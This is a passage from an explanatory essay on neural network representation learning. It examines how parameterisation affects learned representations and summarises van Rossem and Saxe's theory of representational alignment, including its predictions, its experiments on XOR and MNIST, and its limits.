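But the map alone doesn't determine the result. With the same map, the squared model reaches either $(0.39, 0.80)$ or $(0.01, 0.995)$ depending on where it starts. With direct weights, gradient flow and the simplified Adam reach different functions even though they have the same map and start. Gradient noise and weight decay can each change the hidden representation without changing the function. The argument assumes that such details are secondary. That may be reasonable when explaining why networks learn at all, since they learn with many optimisers, but it is less reasonable when explaining why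 two networks have the same representation, because these details can determine whether they do.

### A theory that leaves the architecture out

Parameterisation may not always have a large effect. *When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) argues that some of what happens during learning is the same across very different architectures, once the networks are flexible enough.

Their theory divides a network into an encoder, which turns an input into a hidden representation, and a decoder, which turns the representation into an output. They track two training examples whose representations are close together. Both halves are smooth, so each is roughly linear over short distances. The researchers apply gradient descent directly to these two linear approximations and ignore the weights that produce them. The architecture enters the theory only through an effective learning rate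 for each half, $1/\tau_h$ for the encoder and $1/\tau_y$ for the decoder, which they fit to the experiment.

From a small start, the theory predicts that the squared distance between the two representations ends at

$$\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert^2 = \sqrt{\frac{\tau_y}{\tau_h}}\;\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\,\lVert y_1-y_2\rVert.$$

Inputs with the same label merge, and inputs with different labels end up further apart if they started further apart. When the initial weights are large, the distance instead depends mainly on the inputs and the random values of those weights. These two cases are the theory's version of rich and lazy training.

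Intuitively, a smooth decoder can't treat nearby representations independently. If two examples have the same label and the network already gets one right, moving the other's representation towards that one's will help. If their labels differ, the decoder can't give both the right outputs until their representations move apart.

van Rossem and Saxe trained a 20-layer network on two examples, then varied its connections and activation function. After they fitted the two learning rates, the theory matched how the distances changed during training in all the variants. It also predicted the final representation of a large network on XOR, a task with four inputs and two labels, where inputs with the same label merged. On MNIST, the predicted and actual distances between 100 handwritten digits had a correlation of 0.70, or 0.51 without the pairs that show the same digit.

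The theory has clear limits, most of which van Rossem and Saxe acknowledge. In a two-layer network trained on XOR, only one of the two pairs merged, so the architecture mattered when the network was small. In the 20-layer network, the theory was accurate only in the later half of its layers. The MNIST prediction needed an extra correction because distances computed one pair at a time may not fit together into a single geometry. Van Rossem and Saxe also see no clear way to extend the theory to larger datasets.

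The theory also depends on a choice of parameterisation. As they note, its equations are those of a two-layer linear network with a different learning rate for each layer, so it amounts to the claim that many large networks behave locally as if they shared this parameterisation. That is compatible with the two-weight example, where each weight has its own pair of numbers and the model is far from flexible. It also explains how architectures could differ in detail and still score highly on similarity. If the same two learning rates apply to every pair of inputs, they change only the overall scale of the representation, which does not affect CKA.

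van Rossem and Saxe suggest that this process may help networks generalise, because from a small start the fastest way to learn may be to let similar examples share a representation. Their formula, however, contains only the training inputs and their labels. With random labels it would still predict that inputs with the same label merge, much as they do in neural collapse, so these universal dynamics don't guarantee good predictions either.
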